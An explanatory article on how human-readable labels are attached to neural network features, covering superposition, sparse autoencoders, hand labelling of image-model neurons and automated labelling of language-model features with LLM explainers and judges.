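# How human meaning is attached to the learned features of neural networks

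## What a feature is and what a label says about it

Feature labelling means attaching short descriptions in human language to the internal parts of a neural network. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a network until its outputs are good, and nobody decides in advance what each part will do. Researchers then look at what a part responds to and give it a label such as "plural nouns" or "mentions of coffee". Feature labelling is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

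### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Layers of arithmetic, applied one after another, then transform these lists, and the last list determines the probabilities of the next token. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that some part of the network produces for a given input.

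Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which transforms the information at each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a picture of this design that interpretability researchers still use. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each block reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After layer L the vector is therefore a plain sum:

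h(L) = embedding + everything the attention and MLP blocks have added in layers 1 to L

The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. All information passed between layers goes through it, so it is a natural place to look for what a model has computed so far.

### Neurons and directions

The simplest part to label is a neuron, one hidden unit of an MLP block. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by this activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). We can therefore ask both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual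 stream when it fires.

A direction is more general. Take an activation h with entries h₁ to hₙ and choose n weights u₁ to uₙ. The activation of the direction u is

u · h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ

A neuron is the special case of a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, as Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. In the residual stream, researchers have little choice but to work with directions. Rotating the whole vector, and the weights that read and write it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the vector's individual entries have no special standing. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This breaks the rotational symmetry and makes neurons more likely to be individually meaningful, though it doesn't guarantee that they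 are.

"Feature" is a loose word for any such unit once somebody treats it as standing for something. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, dictionary entries (explained below) and circuit nodes among the things called features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and found problems with each. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" counts as one. If it is any property that people understand, the definition excludes properties that a protein-folding model may have discovered before chemists did. They leaned towards a third definition, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition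 than most people do, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it.

### Why one neuron may need several names

Many neurons don't fit a single label. In a small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an older image model responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these, which respond to several things that people regard as unrelated, are called polysemantic.

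The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A small example shows how that could work. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three concepts, and that it assigns each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart:

- coffee: (0.5, 0.87)
- football: (0.5, −0.87)
- tax law: (−1, 0)

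The network records a text by adding up the directions of the concepts in it. It reads a concept back by taking the dot product of the stored pair and that concept's direction, as in the formula for u · h, and setting negative results to zero.

| Concepts in the text | Stored pair | Coffee read-out | Football read-out | Tax law read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
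| football | (0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tax law | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| coffee and football | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two numbers can hold three concepts without error as long as texts mention one concept at a time. When two concepts are present, both signals drop by half, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The method therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each concept is absent most of the time. Somebody labelling neurons would look at the first number alone, which is 0.5 for coffee and 0.5 for football. That number is polysemantic, although each of the three directions has a single clear meaning.

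Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn arrangements of this kind. They trained a network to compress a list of artificial features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), the same read-out as in the table plus an adjustable offset b. With two dimensions and five features that were always present, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so interference between features can be slight in larger spaces.

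Superposition can happen, but it may not be the cause of every polysemantic neuron in a large language model, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues argue that polysemanticity can arise without it. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model is certain there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. In 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic image-model cases, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported in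 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models can be described concisely after all.

### Sparse autoencoders

If clean features do lie along unknown directions, somebody has to find the directions. Since 2023 the most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder, a decoder and a training objective:

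z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here x is an activation from the model under study. The encoder matrix E and the offsets b and c turn x into a longer list z, most of whose entries should be zero. The decoder D turns z back into x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of D is a direction, and the entries z₁ to zₘ are the amounts of each direction that go into x̂. The columns form the dictionary, and each column, together with its entry in z, is a unit that can receive a label. Bricken and colleagues worked mainly with a dictionary of 4,096 directions for a block of 512 neurons, and trained it on 8 billion activations.

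The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty uses the sum of the entries as a substitute for the number of active entries. Penalising the number itself would be ideal, but a count changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. Researchers also usually fix every column of D at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the entries and lengthening the columns to compensate, with no real gain in sparsity.

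Nothing in this objective rewards readability. It doesn't include words, human judgements or the model's later output. Researchers hope that sparse entries will be readable, and they often are. But Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric that tracked readability and found none that satisfied them, so they relied on several rough guides, including looking at the features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that pursuing sparsity to the extreme leads to a dictionary with one entry for every data point, which nobody could read.

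A feature therefore gets its label only after it has been learned. The simplest labeling method uses top-activating examples. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records how strongly the feature fires on every token, and reads the passages where it fires most strongly. Whatever those passages have in common becomes the candidate label. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this method yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions, and that readers tend to find the concepts they already have.

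Reading only a feature's strongest examples can also make it look purer than it is. One entry in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary fires on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry fired. That share was 98% where the activation was above 5, but only 25% where the entry was barely active.

### Three claims behind the word "coffee"

A person who writes "coffee" next to a feature may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, for example, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined ready-made SAEs for Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. One feature, in layer 18, had the machine-written label "mentions of coffee and related terms".

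The most modest claim is that the feature fires when the concept is present. A coffee feature should fire whenever a text mentions coffee, and only then. Ronge and colleagues gave the model a paragraph about a café in English, German and Japanese, and the feature fired on and around the coffee words in all three. They also wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, from quantum physics up to a cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse, and both the peak and the average activation rose with each level. The feature did miss some terms, such as "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". These results make the label credible, but they come from too few sentences to estimate an error rate.

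A second claim is that the feature changes the output in ways that fit the concept. Researchers test this by changing the feature's activation and observing what the model writes. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the unaltered model continued with margaritas and mojitos, but with the feature turned up, it wrote about coffee. With the feature turned down, the model no longer answered "coffee" when the prompt described a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. This evidence is independent of the first kind because neither training the SAE nor writing the label used the feature's effect on output.

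Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish the information present in a part of a network, the information that later computation uses, and the role that the part plays in that computation. Intervening on a feature can show that it affects the output while leaving several accounts of its role possible. The rest of the network may also react to the intervention, and part of the observed effect may come from that reaction.

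The strongest claim is that the feature represents coffee. What counts as representing a concept is a philosophical question as well as an experimental one. Ronge and colleagues adopt a two-part test from Freiesleben as a working hypothesis. To represent a concept, a part of the model must activate on instances of it, and manipulating that part must change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. The layer-18 feature meets this standard reasonably well.

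Another feature shows why the test needs examples chosen to challenge the label. It is in layer 29 and was labelled "references to coffee", but it fires on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and prompted the model with a funeral at which five people lowered something, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote words like "casket" instead. The feature's firing and its effect both follow the string "coff". Somebody who tested it only on texts about drinks would have seen it fire where the label predicts, and would probably have found that turning it down suppressed the word "coffee" too, so the label would have looked right.

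Even a label that survives such tests identifies one representation of a concept, and the model may have others. Barez and colleagues point out that although researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers models towards or away from refusing requests, other structures that matter for refusal may exist elsewhere in the same model.

### From single labels to a whole model

It is unclear whether labeling features one by one can produce a readable account of what a general model knows. The SAEs that Ronge and colleagues used have about 32,000 features for each of 32 layers, so labeling all of them would take about a million labels, even though the model is fairly small. Bricken and colleagues give three conditions for such a set of features to be useful. People must be able to describe when each feature is active, its effects on later computation must be consistent with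 that description, and the features together must account for a significant part of what the layer does. Testing individual labels does not check the third condition.

For years this was the field's central ambition. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the long-term agenda at the AI company Anthropic as fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It also reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) describes that team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can measure. Two of the groups that had pursued a complete account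 of models therefore no longer put it first, though neither change proves that labels cannot add up to such an account.

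## How people label features by hand

People label features by hand in two ways. In open inspection, a person looks at what makes a feature fire, thinks of a label and tests it. In matching, people label a collection of data with concepts from a fixed list, and each feature then gets the concept that best fits its activations. Most classic examples come from image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories.

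### Open inspection

The most thorough example concerns InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, also called GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a group of its neurons that seemed to respond to curved lines and edges, although the network was trained only to choose the right category for a whole photograph. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron repeats the same calculation at many positions in the image and produces a map of activations.

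An inspector begins with two sets of pictures. One holds the neuron's top-activating examples from a collection of photographs. The other holds synthetic images, which a program makes by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. A photograph contains many things at once, so an inspector can mistake which of them the neuron responds to. Clocks were common among the photographs that most strongly activated one of the curve neurons, and somebody who saw only those might have labelled it "clocks". That mistake is less likely with synthetic images, because everything in them is there to raise the activation. But synthetic images show only the neuron's most extreme response, so the inspector also needs photographs to see what it responds to in practice.

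If both sets suggest curves, the inspector has a candidate label. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence for theirs:

- Synthetic images that strongly activated the neurons reliably contained curves.
- The photographs that activated each neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected angle. Those that activated it moderately tended to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a different angle.
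- Drawings of curves activated the neurons as expected across different backgrounds and degrees of curvature. Straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly.
- When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. Together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.
- The weights leading into the neurons formed a recognisable method for detecting curves.
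- Neurons in the next layer that used their output responded to shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- The researchers built a replacement by setting all its weights by hand, following their understanding of the method, and it behaved much like the original.

The evidence from the weights is especially useful because it doesn't depend on which pictures the researchers chose. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later described the method and the reconstruction in full.

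"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) separated four claims: that curves cause the neurons to fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; that the neurons respond to a wide variety of curves, whatever their colour, brightness or texture; that they have no important second function; and that as a group they cover every angle. To look for a second function in neuron 3b:379, Cammarata took a fixed number of images from each range of activation, more than 800 in all, and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without a curve.

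The four groups separated cleanly by activation, with curves producing the strongest. But strong activations are rare. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many images that activated it had no curve that Cammarata could see. When the researchers weighted each activation by its strength and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They suggested that labelling errors and noise explained the rest. This had some support, because visualisations of what had driven the neuron showed faint curves in many of the images where Cammarata had seen none, and he had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The researchers called the neuron a superhuman curve detector in such cases. This reasoning is risky because if researchers can trust the neuron's activation over a person's judgement about what counts as a curve, it becomes harder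 to use any image as evidence that the label is wrong.

Drawings are a firmer test because the researcher knows exactly what is in them. Some simple drawn curves pushed the curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. Angles and straight edges also activated them, but less. Tiny changes in a drawing's angle or curvature sometimes changed the activation greatly. The label "curve" therefore fits strong activations well but is less precise for weak ones.

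Sometimes even clear evidence doesn't settle which label to use. A neuron in the following layer, 4a:406, looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. *Curve Detectors* suggests "tilted 3D circle" as a better description, but treats the choice between an abstract shape and an everyday object as a matter of judgement.

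Other researchers have reused these tests. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the same kind of drawn curves to learned features as well as to the original neurons. It also reports that a copy of InceptionV1 in another software library differed slightly in one normalisation step, which changed the model's behaviour significantly until the researchers corrected it. Labels made using one copy of a network may therefore be wrong for another copy that is supposed to be identical.

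### Matching features to a fixed list

Open inspection depends on what the inspector notices and thinks of. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, moved most of the human work to an earlier stage. They combined several existing datasets into one called Broden, in which most images have labels for every pixel. Its 1,197 concepts include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Their program then labels each neuron as follows:

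1. It runs all the images through the network and finds the activation that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. In every image, it marks the area where the neuron exceeds that level.
3. It compares the marked area with the area of each concept, by a measure called intersection over union (IoU).
4. It gives the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

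The measure adds up pixels over the whole dataset:

IoU = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of the two areas

Suppose lamps cover 1,000 pixels and the neuron's marked area also covers 1,000. If 500 pixels overlap, the IoU is 500 ÷ 1,500, or 0.33. But an overlap of only 77 pixels is enough to pass the 0.04 threshold, since 77 ÷ 1,923 is just over 0.04. The neuron could be labelled "lamp" even though more than 90% of its marked area lies elsewhere. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of networks, so the choice of threshold matters less for comparing networks than for trusting a particular label.

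The threshold can also be too strict. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label, and a neuron's marked area covers only about 0.5% of positions, so if a colour fills more than an eighth of all pixels, even a neuron that responds only to that colour cannot reach an IoU of 0.04.

To test the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most activated each neuron of AlexNet, another early classifier, and asked whether a label described most of them. They counted only neurons whose description people had been able to agree on. In the first layer, raters accepted 37% of the program's labels and 82% of those that people had written. In the fifth layer, the figures were 71% and 91%. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early layers respond to, which probably explains much of the gap in the first layer. In one case, people labelled a neuron "windows" and the program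 labelled it "chequered". Testing the neuron on drawings of chequerboards, rather than photographs of buildings, might show which label is better.

Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether individual neurons deserve labels. When they rotated a layer's activations, which mixes the neurons but preserves all the information, the number of distinct concepts that matched fell by 80%. This was evidence that the layer's individual neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions do.

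Critics have said that the method explained little. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only a small fraction of neurons passed the 0.04 threshold even in the best-performing network, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any neuron. A match also does not show that the network uses the neuron in the way the label suggests, because the method includes no intervention. *CoSy* (2024) adds that the method works only on datasets with pixel-level labels, which are expensive to make.

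A more basic limitation of matching is that it can only assign concepts from a fixed list, while a person inspecting a neuron can invent a new description. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons in InceptionV1 that fire when one side of their field of view has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues think these neurons help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. They hadn't expected such a feature and were confused by it at first. It doesn't clearly fit any of Broden's categories, so matching would leave the neurons unlabelled or mislabel them with the closest available concept.

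### Starting from a concept

A researcher can also choose a concept first and look for a matching direction in the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors for this purpose. To study stripes, for example, a researcher collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, along with random pictures. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations in one layer, and labels the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which is the concept activation vector, "striped".

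Next, the method tests whether moving along v would change the network's output. For an image x and a category such as zebra, the sensitivity is

S(x) = g(x) · v

where g(x) is the gradient of the zebra output: how much that output would change with a small change in each entry of the layer's activation. The final score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means that more "striped" would almost always make the network more inclined to answer "zebra".

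Even a random set of pictures produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this check rejected "dotted" for zebras despite its high score.

The check doesn't show whether the user's pictures represent the intended concept. Kim and colleagues made a direction for "CEO" from example photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pinstripes came first, probably because the photographs showed people in suits. The direction reflected whatever the photographs had in common, and the person who collected them supplied the label "CEO".

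The method is most useful when an expert already knows which concepts to ask about. Kim and colleagues applied it to a model that grades eye disease in diabetic patients from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often graded such patients as 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give this sign less weight. The scores cover only the concepts someone has thought to test, and the model may rely on others.

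### Longer lists

When a list of concepts has proved too short, some researchers have turned to a larger one, such as WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words from general to specific. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) used an ontology, a structured hierarchy of concepts, with about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia. They studied 64 neurons near the end of a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A logic program then searched the ontology for the class, or combination of classes, that best separated the two groups.

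Each label was tested on new images found by typing the label into an image search. A label passed if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron. Labels from the ontology passed for 20 neurons. Labels from a program that chooses among 20,000 common English words passed for 8, and labels from the language model GPT-4 passed for 27.

Many of the labels that failed had looked excellent at the first stage. "Left foot, mouth" separated one neuron's two groups of images with 99% accuracy, yet only 21% of the new images for that label activated the neuron, compared with 49% of the images for other labels. A longer list of candidate labels makes such chance matches more likely, because more labels are tried on the same few images, so labels must also be tested on new images.

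The 80% rule ignores how often other images activate the neuron. "Crosswalk" was a convincing label because 89% of crosswalk images activated its neuron and only 29% of other images did. "Building" passed with the same 89%, but 72% of other images also activated its neuron, and a further test on held-out images found no significant difference between building images and other images. To address this, Dalal and colleagues separately analyzed how often each neuron activates when its concept is absent.

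In practice, the program could also use only some of the 2 million classes. It could reach a class only through objects that people had marked in the original images, so it missed any pattern that nobody had marked. Explanations written by people still did better in a comparison with human raters than those from the ontology or from GPT-4.

### Can people predict what a feature does?

Another way to judge a feature is to test whether people who have studied its examples can predict its response to new ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this test to see whether neurons in larger image models are more interpretable. This seemed plausible because a larger network has less need to pack several features into one neuron, and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

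In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least. Two new images appeared between the two sets, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the neuron more. A random guess would be right half the time. The study covered 767 neurons from nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

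When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all the models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some seemed harder. Training on 400 million images instead of about 1 million made little difference. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every model where the researchers tested both, which is a reason not to rely on synthetic images alone.

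The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the neurons, because the new images came from the extremes of the neurons' activations. The researchers repeated the test on two models with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images as examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a neuron most strongly without understanding its ordinary behaviour. Participants also didn't have to write labels, so they could succeed by noticing a similar colour or texture and still be unable to describe what the neuron responds to.

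Testing people is expensive, so the same group looked for a substitute. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gave the task to a program that measures how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of examples E. The program computes

p = σ(α[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

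Here plus signs mark strongly activating images and minus signs mark weakly activating ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is a constant the researchers fitted to a small part of the human data. The probability p of a correct choice is high when each new image looks more like its own group than the other group. The neuron's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

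These scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 for individual neurons, close to the researchers' estimated limit of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. For averages over whole models, the correlation was 0.98. The program also correctly predicted which untested neurons people would find easiest and hardest. The researchers scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable neurons. Because the score is based on visual similarity, it may underrate features whose examples share a meaning but look different.

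### Scoring a label with a rubric

For language models, Bricken and colleagues had a person form an interpretation of each feature and grade how well it held up. The annotator, one of the authors, didn't know whether he was grading a neuron or an entry in their sparse autoencoder's dictionary. To avoid judging features only by their strongest examples, the team divided each one's activations into 11 equal ranges and graded the ranges separately. The rubric had five parts:

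| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens on which the feature fires strongly | 0–5 |
| Fit with the next tokens that the feature makes more likely | 0–3 |
| Whether any next tokens that don't fit have clearly different effect sizes | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth question doesn't apply when the fit with the next tokens is perfect. The annotator graded 412 ranges from 162 neurons and dictionary entries. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median dictionary entry scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

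This rubric is more demanding than the image-choice task because the annotator must state an interpretation and grade it on both when the feature fires and how it affects the output. But only one person did this, grading his own interpretations, so the scores don't show whether a second annotator would have agreed. The median neuron's score of zero means only that he found no pattern in the examples he saw.

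### The cost of labelling by hand

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their image-choice test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000. Labelling that many neurons at five minutes each would take less than 600 hours, which is feasible for a small team. Dictionaries for language models are far larger. One that Anthropic trained in 2024 has about 34 million features:

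34,000,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 2.8 million hours

At 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 1,400 years to label a single dictionary for a single model. Labellers could save time by giving similar features the same label, but the labels would then no longer distinguish those features. Labelling features in fields such as biology would also require experts.

A person can read some examples and write down a guess at a feature's meaning in five minutes. *Curve Detectors* reports that its team expected to understand ten neurons in a week but spent months on them, although they grasped the basics at first glance. Quick labels may often be right, but finding out which ones are right takes much longer. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing their 70 million neurons with human participants would cost more than a billion dollars. At that rate, testing 34 million features would cost roughly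 half a billion dollars.

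## How language models write labels

Language models have made labels cheap to write. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that their pipeline could label a million features for $200. At that price, labeling the dictionary of 34 million features, which would take one person 1,400 years, would cost about $6,800, not counting any tests of the labels.

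Most pipelines start with the same step as a human labeler, collecting passages on which a feature fires, often the ones that activate it most strongly. A program puts these passages into a prompt, marks where the feature fired, and asks another language model, the explainer, what they have in common. The explainer's reply, a short phrase, becomes the label. Many pipelines also test the label.

### GPT-4 labels GPT-2

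At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) built the first large pipeline of this kind, described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and generated each neuron's label from the 20 pieces that activated it most strongly.

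To test a label, Bills and colleagues used a second language model as a judge, which they called the simulator. The judge saw the label and a passage but not the neuron's activations, and had to predict the activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10. Its prediction for a token was an average weighted by its own probabilities:

s = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 10 × P(10)

The label's score was the correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a, where s̄ and ā are their averages:

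r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) ÷ √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²]

Suppose a neuron fires strongly on "due" and weakly on "Friday" in the sentence below, and we want to compare two labels for it (the numbers are invented).

| | Essays | are | due | on | Friday | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | |
| Predicted from "deadlines" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.09 |

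The first label scores much higher, although the judge did not predict the weak activation. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the score would be the same if the judge had predicted 4 for "due" instead of 8.

Most of GPT-4's labels did badly on this test. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. Stronger explainers wrote better labels, but scores fell sharply for neurons in larger models.

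A low score can mean that the explainer missed a pattern or that the neuron has no short description. To look into this, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easier to describe, alternating between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the label better. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. So GPT-4 could write high-scoring labels for suitable directions. But the search had optimised the directions for this score, and it's not clear how much they matter in the model's computation.

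The labels also described only the text on which a neuron fires and left out what its firing does. OpenAI noted that a neuron that fires on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels by intervention and found little sign that even the most confidently labelled neurons had the effects their labels implied.

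### Choosing and revising labels

Later researchers first improved the prompt. GPT-4 had received each passage as a column of tokens with their activations beside them, which is hard to read. The research group EleutherAI kept the sentences whole and marked the tokens with high activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the research group Transluce, compared the two formats for *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* and found that the marked sentences led to better labels.

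Choi and colleagues got their largest improvement by having the explainer write many labels for each neuron and keeping the one with the highest score. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fired on pieces of words such as "stab" and "LAB", and on similar letters in Russian. One candidate label, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored only 0.01, but it might have been kept if the explainer had written just one label. Another candidate, a list of word fragments like "ab", scored 0.86.

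Scoring 25 labels per neuron with a large model would have been too slow, so they trained a small model to predict activations from a label. They then trained the explainer, GPT-4o mini, on the best of 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons. The best of 50 labels from the trained explainer scored the same on average as the best of 150 from the original. They used the trained explainer to label all 458,752 neurons of the Llama model, with separate labels for positive and negative activations. This cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

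On 100 neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, and labels written by one of the researchers scored 0.55. The difference is real but doesn't show that the explainer was better at interpreting neurons. It tried 25 labels per neuron and the researcher tried about three, so the explainer had more chances to find a high-scoring phrase. The judge had also been trained on machine-written labels. With a judge that had no such training, the gap was smaller, with the automatic labels scoring 0.38 and the human labels 0.34. Both comparisons relied mostly on top-activating examples. We can't compare these scores directly with the average of 0.151 in Bills and colleagues' study, because the models, texts and judges were different.

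Some methods revise a label after testing it. Bills and colleagues raised scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then showing it how the neuron responded to them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) later gave more of this work to an AI agent, which proposes competing labels and writes prompts to test them. They report that this produces better labels than a single attempt, both for features of Gemma 2 models and for neurons of transformers with sparse weights.

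### Labels for millions of features

Paulo and colleagues (2025) built an open pipeline for labeling the much larger number of features in sparse autoencoders. They applied it to Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries with up to 262,000 features. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature.

The label depends on which passages the explainer is given. Given only the top-activating examples for one feature, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it produced a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Paulo and colleagues gave each label a detection score, the share of passages that a judge, using only the label, correctly sorts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The broad label scored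 0.93 and the narrow one 0.74.

A broad sample can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the top examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. Examples from the whole range led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Broader samples gave better results on average, but no way of choosing examples was best for every feature.

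With the broader samples, the median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. Features from sparse autoencoders scored well above neurons. The choice of explainer seems to have mattered less than whether it was labeling features or neurons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a stronger model than Llama at the time, but its labels were not much better, and both models did about as well as a person. These comparisons date from 2024, so we can't tell from them how much today's far more capable models would improve the labels.

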